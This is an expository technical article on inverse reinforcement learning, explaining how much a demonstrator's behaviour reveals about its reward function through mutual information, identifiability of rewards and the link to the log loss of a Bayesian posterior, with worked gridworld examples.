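# How informative a demonstrator is about a reward function, and how to quantify it

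## What does an observer try to learn from a demonstrator?

An observer watches a demonstrator, which can be a person or a machine, and tries to work out its reward function, the rule that scores how good each outcome is for it. The demonstrator knows this rule and acts on it, and its informativeness is how much the observer can learn about the rule from its behaviour. Researchers call the observer's task inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a known reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. The task comes up in robotics, where people can often show a robot what they want without being able to write it down, and in economics, where researchers estimate preferences from what people buy.

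Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen et al., 2018) reproduces his statement of it. The observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment that includes the agent's body. The observer must determine the reward function "that the agent is optimizing". This wording assumes that the agent optimizes something and succeeds. People often don't, and it isn't obvious whether this makes the reward function harder to determine.

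### Why infer a reward instead of copying the behaviour

An observer who only wants to reproduce the behaviour could learn which action the demonstrator takes in each situation, without inferring the reward function. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning, and it works as long as little changes. In a situation that the demonstrator never faced, the observer has no recorded action to copy, but could still use a reward function to rank the outcomes and compute a new plan.

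Osa and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot choosing where to put its feet. A robot that has learned only where the demonstrator stepped has little guidance on new terrain, but one that has learned what makes a foothold stable can choose footholds there. A learned reward function can also help when the robot's body changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". A policy from an imitation method failed completely, while an agent with a recovered reward function developed a new crawling gait. The paper's economic example is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that economists could not tell from past data what a lower tax would do. They instead estimated car owners' preferences under the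 existing tax and computed how the same owners would behave under other rates.

Copying the demonstrator is sometimes better than inferring the reward. Osa and colleagues point out that in many tasks where a robot handles objects, it is hard to find the features of a scene that the reward depends on, but easy to learn the distribution of movements that people make. They advise asking whether the reward or the policy describes the task more compactly. In some cases, the observer's goal is to learn the reward itself, as when a biologist models an animal or a poker program models its opponent.

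### The Markov decision process

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, a model of sequential choices under uncertainty. For example, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses a five-by-five grid in which some cells are ice, some are holes, and two contain rewards.

The cells are the *states*. In each ice cell the demonstrator has four *actions*, one for each compass direction. Because the ice is slippery, it moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.8 and slides in one of the two sideways directions with probability 0.2. "Markov" means that these *transition probabilities*, P(s′ | s, a), depend only on the current state s and the action a, not on the route so far. The demonstrator loses 10 points if it falls into a hole and gains some number of points if it enters a reward cell. Either event sends it back to its starting cell.

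A *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 4 received three steps from now counts as 4 × 0.9³, or about 2.9.

The observer knows all of this except the rewards in the two reward cells. The *reward parameter* θ = (θ₁, θ₂) lists these rewards, one number for each cell. In the grid, each number lies between 0 and 4, and the set Θ of possible parameters has 25 members. Before watching, the observer has a *prior* P(θ), which assigns a probability to each member of Θ. An observer with no idea what the rewards are would assign each pair a probability of 1/25.

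A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *return* is the discounted sum of rewards that it earns on average:

E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. A *trajectory* ξ is a finite record of states and actions, such as the demonstrator's first thirty moves. Usually the observer has only trajectories to go on, and must guess at the rest of the policy.

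### From reward to behaviour: the planner

To infer a reward from behaviour, the observer needs a model of how reward leads to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the main difficulties of the field, because the true relation between what people want and what they do is very complex. Chan and colleagues represent this relation by a *planner* d, which maps a reward parameter θ to a policy π = d(θ).

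The simplest planner is the rational one. For every θ it returns a policy with the highest possible return. It can find that policy by working out the value of each action, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best that can follow:

Q_θ(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r_θ(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q_θ(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation. A rational demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q_θ. Chan and colleagues call a demonstrator irrational if its policy earns less than the maximum for at least one θ in Θ. Even someone who plays perfectly for 24 of the 25 pairs and slightly carelessly for the last one counts as irrational.

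The most popular model of imperfect choice is the Boltzmann-rational planner:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q_θ(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q_θ(s, a′))

The demonstrator is more likely to choose better actions, and it makes bad mistakes less often than small ones. The constant β sets how strongly it favours better actions. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows its behaviour approaches that of the rational planner.

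The formula can use different action values. One option is to use the values of the optimal policy, which assume that the demonstrator will make no mistakes after the current action. Chan and colleagues instead replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with an average weighted towards the better actions, so that the values account for later mistakes. Economists derive the same exponential form from different assumptions. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people choose perfectly, but their choices look random to the observer because they depend partly on temporary preferences that the observer cannot see.

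### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Once the observer has a prior and a planner, Bayes' rule does the rest:

P(θ | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | θ) P(θ)

The left side is the *posterior*, the observer's probabilities after seeing the trajectory. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this approach. It models the demonstrator with the exponential formula, using the optimal policy's action values. It assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximize its reward and that its policy stays the same over time. The second assumption, which fails if the demonstrator is still learning, lets the observer multiply the probabilities of the separate actions to get P(ξ | θ).

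Suppose the grid is cut down to one ice cell, with one reward cell above it and another below, and no slipping. The demonstrator steps up to collect θ₁ or down to collect θ₂, then returns to the ice. The observer considers two hypotheses, θ = (2, 1) and θ = (1, 2), gives each a probability of one half, and takes the demonstrator to be Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. Everything after the return is worth the same for both moves, so only the immediate rewards affect the choice. The probability of a step up is e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73 under (2, 1) and 0.27 under (1, 2).

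The demonstrator steps up. The posterior probability of (2, 1) is then

(0.73 × 0.5) / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.73

and a second step up raises it to 0.88. An observer who took the demonstrator to be perfectly rational would have been certain after the first step. One who assumed β = 0 would still be at one half after a thousand. The same step supports any of these conclusions, depending on the planner that the observer assumes.

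### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

An observer choosing between only two hypotheses can identify the right one by watching long enough, but this may never be possible with a larger set. For any observed policy, there is a large set of reward functions that make it optimal, a problem Ng and Russell (2000) called "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward stays undetermined even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Russell had already recognised in 1998.

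The simplest case is a reward of zero everywhere. A policy is optimal if it chooses an action with the highest value in every state. When all rewards are zero, all action values are zero too, so every policy is optimal. The all-zero reward is therefore consistent with anything a rational demonstrator might do. The same is true of any constant reward, because every policy then earns the same return.

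Less trivial rewards cause the same trouble. Ramachandran and Amir describe a policy whose action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and on to two other states with probability 0.3 each. The demonstrator might value the first state, or either of the others, and all three readings are reasonable. There is also a general recipe for disguising a reward, which Rawat and Rust set out. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and add γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory nearly all the added terms cancel: each step adds a discounted h for the state it enters, and the next step subtracts the same amount. What remains is −h of the starting state, which no choice of policy can alter. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. (In an environment with different transition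 probabilities the disguised reward can lead to different behaviour, so the ambiguity is not always harmless.)

Counting parameters supports the same conclusion. With ten states and two actions, a policy has ten free probabilities, one for each state, while a reward function that may differ for every state and action has twenty unknown numbers.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator removes some of this ambiguity. In the one-cell example, the all-zero reward makes steps up and down equally likely, so a long run of mostly upward steps is strong evidence against it. But the choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two action values. If each reward cell can be worth any whole number of points from 0 to 4, then (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3) all give a step up the same probability of 0.73, and no amount of observation can distinguish them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse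 Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers the rational model, the Boltzmann model and a third standard model based on maximum entropy, and under each of them a whole set of rewards fits the demonstrator's policy.

One response is to add a rule that picks a single reward from the set. Ng and Russell choose one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from worse policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) similarly maximizes the gap in return between the demonstrators and a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. Ramachandran and Amir instead keep the whole posterior over rewards. They also proved that, when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior under which most states are likely to have almost no reward. Ng and Russell's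 rule is therefore an implicit prior, and it seems better to state it openly. Keeping the posterior also lets the observer measure how much uncertainty remains.

### Entropy, in bits and nats

The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(θ) = −Σ P(θ) log P(θ)

with the sum running over all the values that θ can take. A fair coin shows how it works. Each side has probability 1/2, and with logarithms to base 2 the entropy comes to exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because someone who always guesses heads is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

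With the natural logarithm, entropy is measured in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats, and the same coins have entropies of 0.69 and 0.33 nats. The unit matters when comparing published figures, since papers do not always name it. For example, Chan and colleagues have a driving task with four possible rewards, and their figures imply a starting uncertainty of 1.386. That is the natural logarithm of 4, so they are using nats, and the same uncertainty is 2 bits.

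In the one-cell example with two hypotheses, the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The first step up reduces it to 0.84 bits and the second to 0.53. An observer who considers all 25 pairs equally likely starts with log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits. If the true pair is (2, 1), even unlimited observation only narrows the candidates to the four pairs that differ by one point, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. A demonstrator with another planner, or the same one in another grid, would leave a different amount. The average reduction in uncertainty is the mutual information between the reward parameter and the policy. It depends on the prior, the environment and the planner, and a better inference method cannot increase it. How much the demonstrator's behaviour can reveal is therefore a question to settle before designing an algorithm or collecting more trajectories.

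## How does mutual information measure what a policy reveals?

Chan and colleagues measure a demonstrator's informativeness by the mutual information between the reward parameter and the demonstrator's whole policy:

I(θ; d(θ)) = H(θ) − H(θ | d(θ))

The first term is the entropy of the prior. The second is the *conditional entropy*, which is the average entropy of the observer's posterior after learning the demonstrator's policy, with each possible policy weighted by its probability. This average is also the lowest log loss that any observer can reach. The difference between the two terms is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy and the reward are independent.

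A real observer sees only a finite number of actions, not the exact probabilities behind them, so I(θ; d(θ)) is an upper bound on how much it can learn about θ.

### Rewards that share a policy

A planner assigns exactly one policy to each reward parameter θ. The demonstrator may choose its actions at random, but θ determines the probabilities. The planner therefore divides Θ into groups of parameters that share a policy. An observer who learns the policy can tell which group θ belongs to, but cannot distinguish between the parameters in that group.

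This makes the mutual information easy to calculate. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(d(θ)) − H(d(θ) | θ). The last term is zero, because anyone who knows the reward and the planner can work out the policy. What remains is the entropy of the groups:

I(θ; d(θ)) = −Σ P(G) log P(G)

where the sum runs over the groups G, and P(G) is the total prior probability of the rewards in a group.

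Take four equally likely rewards, with a starting uncertainty of 2 bits. If the planner gives two of them one policy and the other two another, each group has probability 1/2 and the policy carries 1 bit. If three rewards share a policy and the fourth has its own, the policy carries

−(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) = 0.811 bits

If all four have different policies, the policy carries the full 2 bits, and if all four share one, it carries nothing.

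These figures are averages. In the three-and-one case, an observer gains 2 bits from seeing the policy of the single reward, because it then knows the reward, but only 0.415 bits from seeing the shared policy, because three candidates remain. The second outcome is three times as likely, so the average is 0.811 bits.

The one-cell grid is a larger case, with 25 equally likely pairs of rewards above and below the ice. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's policy depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The nine possible differences correspond to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 pairs, so the policy carries 3.00 of the 4.64 bits needed to identify the pair. A rational demonstrator goes to the better cell. If it tosses a coin when the cells are equal, it has three possible policies, corresponding to 10, 10 and 5 pairs, and its policy carries 1.52 bits. If it always goes up when they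 are equal, it has two possible policies, corresponding to 15 and 10 pairs, and its policy carries 0.97 bits. Both versions earn the highest possible return, so "rational" does not fully specify a planner without a rule for breaking ties.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls such a division of the rewards an *invariance partition* and derives it for the standard planners when the reward can be any function of state, action and next state. Two rewards give the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when some combination of two kinds of change turns one into the other. One is the disguise described earlier, which adds γh(s′) − h(s) to each reward. The other moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. For rational demonstrators, the paper settles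 how to handle ties by considering an optimal policy that takes every optimal action with some probability. Two rewards give the same policy of this kind exactly when they agree on which actions are optimal in each state. Skalse and Abate later obtain the same groups.

The number of bits in a partition depends on the observer's prior, but some comparisons hold under every prior. If one planner's groups all fit inside another's, its policy carries at least as much information. Often neither partition fits inside the other. Suppose that one demonstrator's policy separates reward *a* from *b*, *c* and *d*, while another's separates *d* from *a*, *b* and *c*. If the four rewards are equally likely, each policy carries 0.811 bits, and an observer who learns both gains 1.5 bits, because together they separate *a* and *d* from each other and from the rest. With unequal probabilities, either policy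 could carry more than the other. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when neither of two data sources' partitions fits inside the other, combining the sources leaves less ambiguity than either source alone.

### Upper bounds

The policy cannot remove more uncertainty than the observer starts with, so I(θ; d(θ)) ≤ H(θ). Entropy is highest when all rewards are equally likely, so H(θ) ≤ log |Θ|, where |Θ| is the number of possible rewards.

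There is a second limit when the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. With |A| actions available in each of |S| states, there are |A|^|S| such policies. The mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the policy, which is at most the logarithm of this number. Chan and colleagues combine the two limits:

I(θ; d(θ)) ≤ min( log |Θ|, |S| log |A| )

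An environment with ten states and two actions has 1,024 deterministic policies, so a deterministic demonstrator can reveal at most 10 bits, even if Θ has a million members. In the one-cell grid, the limit is one bit.

The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator exceeds that limit with its 3.00 bits because its policy is not deterministic. The probability of a step up can take any value between 0 and 1, and the observer is assumed to know it exactly. The second limit does not apply to random policies, so the only remaining limit is log |Θ|. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Information measures* show that the mutual information between a continuous quantity and itself is infinite. If Θ is continuous and every θ in an interval gives a slightly different policy, the policy therefore carries infinitely many bits. This is correct, since knowing the probability exactly would identify θ exactly, but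 it is of little use to an observer who must estimate that probability from behaviour.

### From the policy to a trajectory

An observer who watches the demonstrator gets a trajectory ξ, which depends on the reward only through the policy. Once the policy is fixed, chance decides which actions the demonstrator takes and where the environment sends it, and neither adds anything about θ. The *data-processing inequality* covers this situation:

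I(θ; ξ) ≤ I(θ; d(θ))

The proof splits the information that the policy and the trajectory carry together in two ways. Writing π for the policy,

I(θ; π) + I(θ; ξ | π) = I(θ; ξ) + I(θ; π | ξ)

On the left, I(θ; ξ | π) is the information about θ that the trajectory adds once the policy is known, which is zero. On the right, I(θ; π | ξ) is the information about θ that the policy adds once the trajectory is known, which cannot be negative. The inequality follows, and its two sides differ by exactly I(θ; π | ξ).

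The argument requires that the starting state not depend on the reward. Chan and colleagues define a joint prior over starting states and rewards, which would allow a demonstrator to start near what it likes. The starting state would then itself be evidence about the reward. In their simulations, they fix the starting state when generating a trajectory.

The same inequality applies to anything the observer computes from the trajectory. A summary, a compressed recording or an estimate of the reward cannot contain more information about θ than the trajectory does. Some summaries preserve all of it. In the one-cell grid, the numbers of steps up and down contain as much information about θ as the full sequence, because the order of the steps adds none.

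Longer trajectories narrow the gap but do not always close it. Skalse and colleagues point out that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has some chance of taking every action, so with unlimited data the observer learns its policy in every reachable state. An optimal demonstrator may never enter some of these states. The observer then knows only that nothing there is good enough to attract it, which is consistent with many reward functions.

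### A worked example

The gap can be very large even in a tiny environment. Chan and colleagues use a family of environments with one state and two actions in one of their proofs. The smallest useful member of this family has two possible reward functions. Action 1 gives a reward of θ, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and action 2 gives a reward of 0. The observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about θ.

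Suppose the reward for action 1 is either 1 or 2, and the reward for any other action is 0. A rational demonstrator takes action 1 in both cases. Because both reward functions lead to the same policy, the mutual information between the policy and the reward function is 0 bits.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βθ)). At β = 1, this probability is 0.731 if θ = 1 and 0.881 if θ = 2. Because the two policies differ, knowing the policy gives the full bit of information about θ. The same is true at every finite β above zero.

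An observer who sees one action learns far less. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of action 1 under the two rewards, and h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, then one action carries

h( (p₁ + p₂)/2 ) − ( h(p₁) + h(p₂) )/2

At β = 1 this is 0.710 − 0.684, or about 0.026 bits.

| β | P(action 1) if θ = 1 | P(action 1) if θ = 2 | Bits in the policy | Bits in one action |
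|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.550 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.026 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.953 | 1 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.99995 | 1 | 0.003 |
| rational | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The information in one action is highest near β = 1.6. When β is small, the demonstrator chooses almost at random under either reward. When β is large, it nearly always takes action 1 under either reward, so an action reveals little unless it is a mistake. At β = 5, mistakes occur about once in 150 actions if θ = 1 and once in 22,000 if θ = 2.

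The information in the policy stays at 1 bit for any finite β, however large, but is zero for the perfectly rational demonstrator. Mutual information with the policy depends only on whether two policies are the same, so a difference in the fifth decimal place counts as much as any other. The information in a trajectory of fixed length falls smoothly to zero as β grows. A theorem about policies may therefore have little bearing on what an observer can learn from thirty actions. Chan and colleagues prove their general results on irrational planners for the policy, but run their simulations on trajectories.

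Both columns depend on the size of θ affecting how often the demonstrator makes mistakes. Skalse and colleagues find the same effect when a person compares pairs of trajectories. Noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity than perfect ones, because the frequency of errors reveals not only which trajectory is better but also by how much. They add that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

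How many actions does the observer need? Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, sets out a standard bound on the probability that an observer picks the wrong one of two hypotheses. It uses the overlap between the two distributions:

ρ = √(p₁p₂) + √((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

The overlap ρ is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no outcome in common. With equal priors, the probability of error is at most ρ/2. For n independent actions the overlaps multiply, so the bound becomes ½ρⁿ. At β = 1 the overlap is 0.9815, and the bound first falls below 5% at 124 actions. Chernoff's slightly tighter bound gives 123.

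These bounds are cautious. A normal approximation to the number of times the demonstrator takes action 2 suggests that the error is already near 5% after about 70 actions. Either way, an observer needs dozens of actions to answer a one-bit question.

A single action can leave the observer less certain than before, although the uncertainty averaged over all possible actions cannot rise. Suppose the observer is 90% sure that θ = 2, an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. If the demonstrator then takes action 2, the probability of θ = 2 falls to 80% and the uncertainty rises to 0.72 bits.

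### How information grows with more data

If Θ is finite, the information levels off as the observer sees more actions. *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information* (Wu, Issa and colleagues, 2020) studies how a secret leaks through repeated noisy observations, such as an attacker's measurements of a computer's behaviour. Its results apply directly to an observer who sees independent actions from a fixed policy.

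Independent observations together carry at most the sum of the information each carries alone. In the two-action example at β = 1, the observer therefore needs at least 38 actions to gain 1 bit. It actually needs more, because later actions partly repeat what earlier ones showed. The total information approaches a limit, which Wu and colleagues identify by grouping parameters that give the same distribution of observations. With a single state, each group contains the parameters that give the same policy, so the limit is I(θ; d(θ)).

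They also prove that the remaining gap shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the two groups that are hardest to tell apart. In the two-action example, the remaining uncertainty eventually halves about every 37 actions. In the one-cell grid at β = 1, it takes about 190 actions to halve. The hardest groups to tell apart there are those where the rewards differ by 3 points and by 4 points, because the demonstrator almost always makes the better choice in both.

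With several states, successive actions are not independent draws from one distribution, because the state changes. The theorem still applies if the demonstrator starts every run from the same state and the observer treats each complete run as one observation.

With a continuous θ, the information keeps growing, though slowly. Haussler and Opper (1996), in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*, review the classical result. If θ consists of k real numbers and the probabilities of the observations change smoothly with them, n independent observations carry about

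(k/2) log n

Ibragimov and Hasminskii derived this first, and Clarke and Barron later worked out the accompanying constant. It depends on the prior and on the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities respond to θ. The logarithm arises because errors in an estimate shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Four times as much data therefore halves the range in which each number plausibly lies, and each halving provides 1 bit of information.

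Suppose θ in the two-action example is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2. At β = 1, ten thousand actions carry a little over 3 bits of information about θ. If a researcher divided the interval into 1,024 values to make Θ finite, the policy would carry 10 bits, but ten thousand actions would still carry only about 3.

The number k counts only what affects the policy. If both rewards in the one-cell grid are continuous, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's actions still depend only on their difference, so k is 1 and the actions never reveal the second number.

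The result also requires smoothness. Haussler and Opper analyse a distribution that begins abruptly at θ, for which the information grows as log n, twice as fast as for a smooth family with one parameter. Rational choice can produce the same rate. Suppose that action 2 now gives a known reward, drawn between 1 and 2 anew at each step, and that a rational demonstrator takes action 1 whenever θ exceeds that reward. Each choice shows whether θ is above or below a known number, and after n choices the observer has usually narrowed θ to an interval of width about 1/n.

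### What the figure depends on

In the last example, changing the environment took the rational demonstrator from revealing nothing to revealing θ as precisely as the observer likes. When there are only two possible rewards, a smaller change is enough to reveal θ. If the demonstrator has a third action that always gives a reward of 1.5, it takes that action when θ = 1 and action 1 when θ = 2, so observing one action reveals the full bit.

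An environment can also remove information. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) describes a demonstrator that prefers either apples or bananas and whose actions bring the wrong result with some probability. When that probability is one half, the action does not affect the outcome. A demonstrator with a fixed policy then has no reason to prefer either action, and the mutual information between its preference and its trajectories is zero.

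The prior matters because it sets the probability of each group. In the three-and-one case above, the policy carries 0.811 bits if the four rewards are equally likely. It carries 1 bit if the reward that is alone in its group has probability one half, and only 0.19 bits if that reward has probability 3%. A researcher who does not want to choose a prior can report the highest value that any prior gives. For a policy, this is the logarithm of the number of groups. That maximum is 1 bit for both the three-and-one and the two-and-two splits, so it does not distinguish between them.

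MIT OpenCourseWare proves that mutual information is unchanged under any one-to-one relabelling of the parameters, so measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars makes no difference. But researchers often treat all values of their chosen parameters as equally likely, in which case choosing the parameters also means choosing a prior. In the one-cell grid, a Boltzmann-rational policy carries 3.00 bits if all 25 pairs are equally likely. If the researcher instead describes the reward by the difference between the cells and treats all nine differences as equally likely, the same policy carries 3.17 bits.

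A finer grid has a larger effect. If each cell can be worth 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 4, there are 81 pairs. The Boltzmann-rational policy then carries 3.88 bits instead of 3.00, although the demonstrator behaves as before. The figure for the rational demonstrator who tosses a coin between equal cells falls from 1.52 bits to 1.39, because ties are rarer. The gap between the two grows from about 1.5 bits to 2.5 only because the researcher listed more rewards. Comparing demonstrators therefore requires the same environment, prior and set of rewards for both, and even then the size of the gap in bits may depend on how finely the researcher divided the rewards.

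## How is informativeness related to the log loss of the posterior?

Researchers who test an observer usually report its log loss. They simulate a demonstrator whose true reward parameter θ* they know, let the observer compute a posterior from a trajectory ξ, and look up the probability that this posterior gives to θ*. The log loss in that case is −log P(θ*|ξ). It is zero if the observer is certain of the right answer, and it grows without limit as the probability of the right answer approaches zero. The expected log loss averages this over the prior and over the trajectories that the demonstrator might produce:

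E[ −log P(θ* | ξ) ]

In the one-cell grid with two equally likely rewards, (2, 1) and (1, 2), a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 steps towards the better cell with probability 0.73. If it does, the observer gives the true reward a probability of 0.73, for a loss of 0.45 bits. Otherwise the observer gives it only 0.27, for a loss of 1.89 bits. The average loss is 0.84 bits, compared with 1 bit for an observer who sees nothing and keeps the prior.

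### Deriving the identity

Written out in full, the average is a sum over every reward and every trajectory:

E[ −log P(θ* | ξ) ] = Σ_θ Σ_ξ P(θ) P(ξ | θ) [ −log P(θ | ξ) ]

By Bayes' rule, P(θ) P(ξ | θ) equals P(ξ) P(θ | ξ). Substituting this and moving P(ξ) outside the inner sum gives

= Σ_ξ P(ξ) Σ_θ P(θ | ξ) [ −log P(θ | ξ) ]

The inner sum is the entropy of the posterior after one particular trajectory. Averaging it over trajectories gives the conditional entropy, and the definition of mutual information does the rest:

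= H(θ | ξ) = H(θ) − I(θ; ξ)

In the example, one step gives 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits of information. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) derives the same result for any experiment on a finite set of unknowns, and watching a demonstrator is one such experiment. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses the equivalence to choose the demonstrator's starting state. The state with the most expected information about the reward is also the one with the lowest expected log loss.

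The substitution works only if the observer applies Bayes' rule with the same P(ξ | θ) that generates the trajectories. If the observer's model of the demonstrator is wrong, the identity fails, and the loss can even exceed H(θ).

### A limit on every inference method

Suppose that the observer reports some other distribution Q(θ | ξ), perhaps from a faster algorithm. Its expected loss is

E[ −log Q(θ* | ξ) ] = H(θ | ξ) + E[ D(P ‖ Q) ]

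where D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(θ | ξ) log [ P(θ | ξ) / Q(θ | ξ) ] is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the true posterior and the reported one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. No procedure can therefore improve on the prior by more than I(θ; ξ) on average, and I(θ; ξ) is itself at most I(θ; d(θ)). In the one-cell grid with 25 pairs, the Boltzmann-rational policy carries 3.00 of the 4.64 bits, so no algorithm can get its expected log loss below 1.64 bits, however long it watches.

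The observer's log loss can rise in individual cases. After one step in the two-reward example, it is higher than at the start in 27% of cases, because the demonstrator happened to step towards the worse cell. After fifteen steps, it is still higher in about 3% of cases. The observer has made no error in these cases, and a researcher who looked at only a few trajectories could easily misjudge the observer.

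For any particular true reward θ, the average gain over trajectories is the divergence between P(ξ | θ) and P(ξ), which cannot be negative. Watching the demonstrator therefore never makes a correct observer worse off on average, whatever the true reward is, although an unlucky trajectory still can.

### Why log loss favours honest probabilities

A score is *proper* if an observer cannot lower its expected loss by reporting anything other than its belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report raises the expected loss. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Good with showing in 1952 that log loss is strictly proper. Misreporting raises the expected log loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the report.

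After seeing one step up, an observer that reports its actual posterior of 0.73 for (2, 1) has an expected log loss of 0.84 bits. Reporting a cautious 0.6 raises the expected loss to 0.89 bits, and reporting an overconfident 0.95 raises it to 1.22 bits, which is worse than ignoring the demonstrator. Other plausible scores can reward overconfidence. If the loss were 1 minus the probability given to the truth, reporting the actual posterior would have an expected loss of 0.39, and the observer could reduce this to 0.27 by claiming to be certain of (2, 1).

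Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the truth. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) give a reason to prefer log loss in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*. They measure the benefit of evidence by how much it lowers the best expected loss, and require that merging possibilities the evidence cannot distinguish should not increase this benefit. They prove that when there are at least three possibilities, mutual information is the only measure that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor.

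The requirement matters here because several rewards often share a policy. Suppose three of four equally likely rewards share one. Learning the policy reduces the expected log loss by 0.811 bits, whether the researcher lists those three rewards separately or as one. It reduces the expected Brier score by 0.25 if they are listed separately and by 0.375 if they are merged, even though the demonstrator behaves identically. With only two possible rewards, many other scores also meet the requirement.

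The choice of score also affects comparisons between algorithms. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that, although all proper scores rank the true posterior first, they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

### Checking the identity on published figures

Chan and colleagues report log losses for simulated drivers that plan three, five or seven steps ahead. With four equally likely rewards, the prior loss is ln 4 = 1.386 nats. For the three-step driver, they give a loss of 0.690 nats (0.995 bits) and an information gain of 0.696 nats (1.004 bits), which add up to the prior loss. For the five-step driver, the loss is 0.824 nats and the gain is 0.562 nats, with the same total.

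These sums are a weak test, since anyone who calculates the gain by subtracting the loss from ln 4 will get them. The individual losses are a better test. If three rewards lead to one behaviour and the fourth to another, the observer is left with three candidates three-quarters of the time, and its expected loss is (3/4) ln 3 = 0.824 nats, which is the five-step driver's figure. A two-and-two split gives ln 2 = 0.693 nats, close to the three-step driver's 0.690. Chan and colleagues report that each of these drivers did show two kinds of behaviour across the four rewards.

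### Exact calculation with a finite set of rewards

With a finite Θ, the observer can compute its posterior exactly. Chan and colleagues do this in small random environments with 64 possible rewards. They compute the demonstrator's policy for each reward and simulate trajectories from it. For each trajectory, the observer applies Bayes' rule to all 64 rewards. The transition probabilities cancel because they are the same for every reward. The average of −log P(θ*|ξ) over the simulations estimates the expected log loss, and subtracting it from H(θ) estimates the mutual information.

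Simulation is necessary because a demonstrator in these environments can produce more than 10¹⁷ thirty-step trajectories. Simulation adds random error but no bias. A researcher can reduce the error by averaging the entropy of each posterior instead of the loss, because the two have the same mean but the entropy does not depend on which reward was the true one.

Exact inference also requires a usable P(ξ | θ). The simulated drivers choose their trajectories by deterministic optimization, so an observer with perfect measurements could distinguish any two rewards whose trajectories differ even slightly. Chan and colleagues instead give the observer what they call a "fake" observation model, a normal distribution centred on the features of the best trajectory for each reward. The width of this distribution partly determines how many bits the drivers appear to reveal.

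### Sampling when the reward is continuous

If θ is continuous, P(θ | ξ) is a probability density, which can exceed 1, so the log loss can be negative. The lowest expected loss is then the conditional *differential entropy* (*Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, 2020). Unlike mutual information, this entropy depends on the units of θ. Measuring a single reward in cents instead of dollars adds log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits to the loss. The gain is therefore safer to compare across studies.

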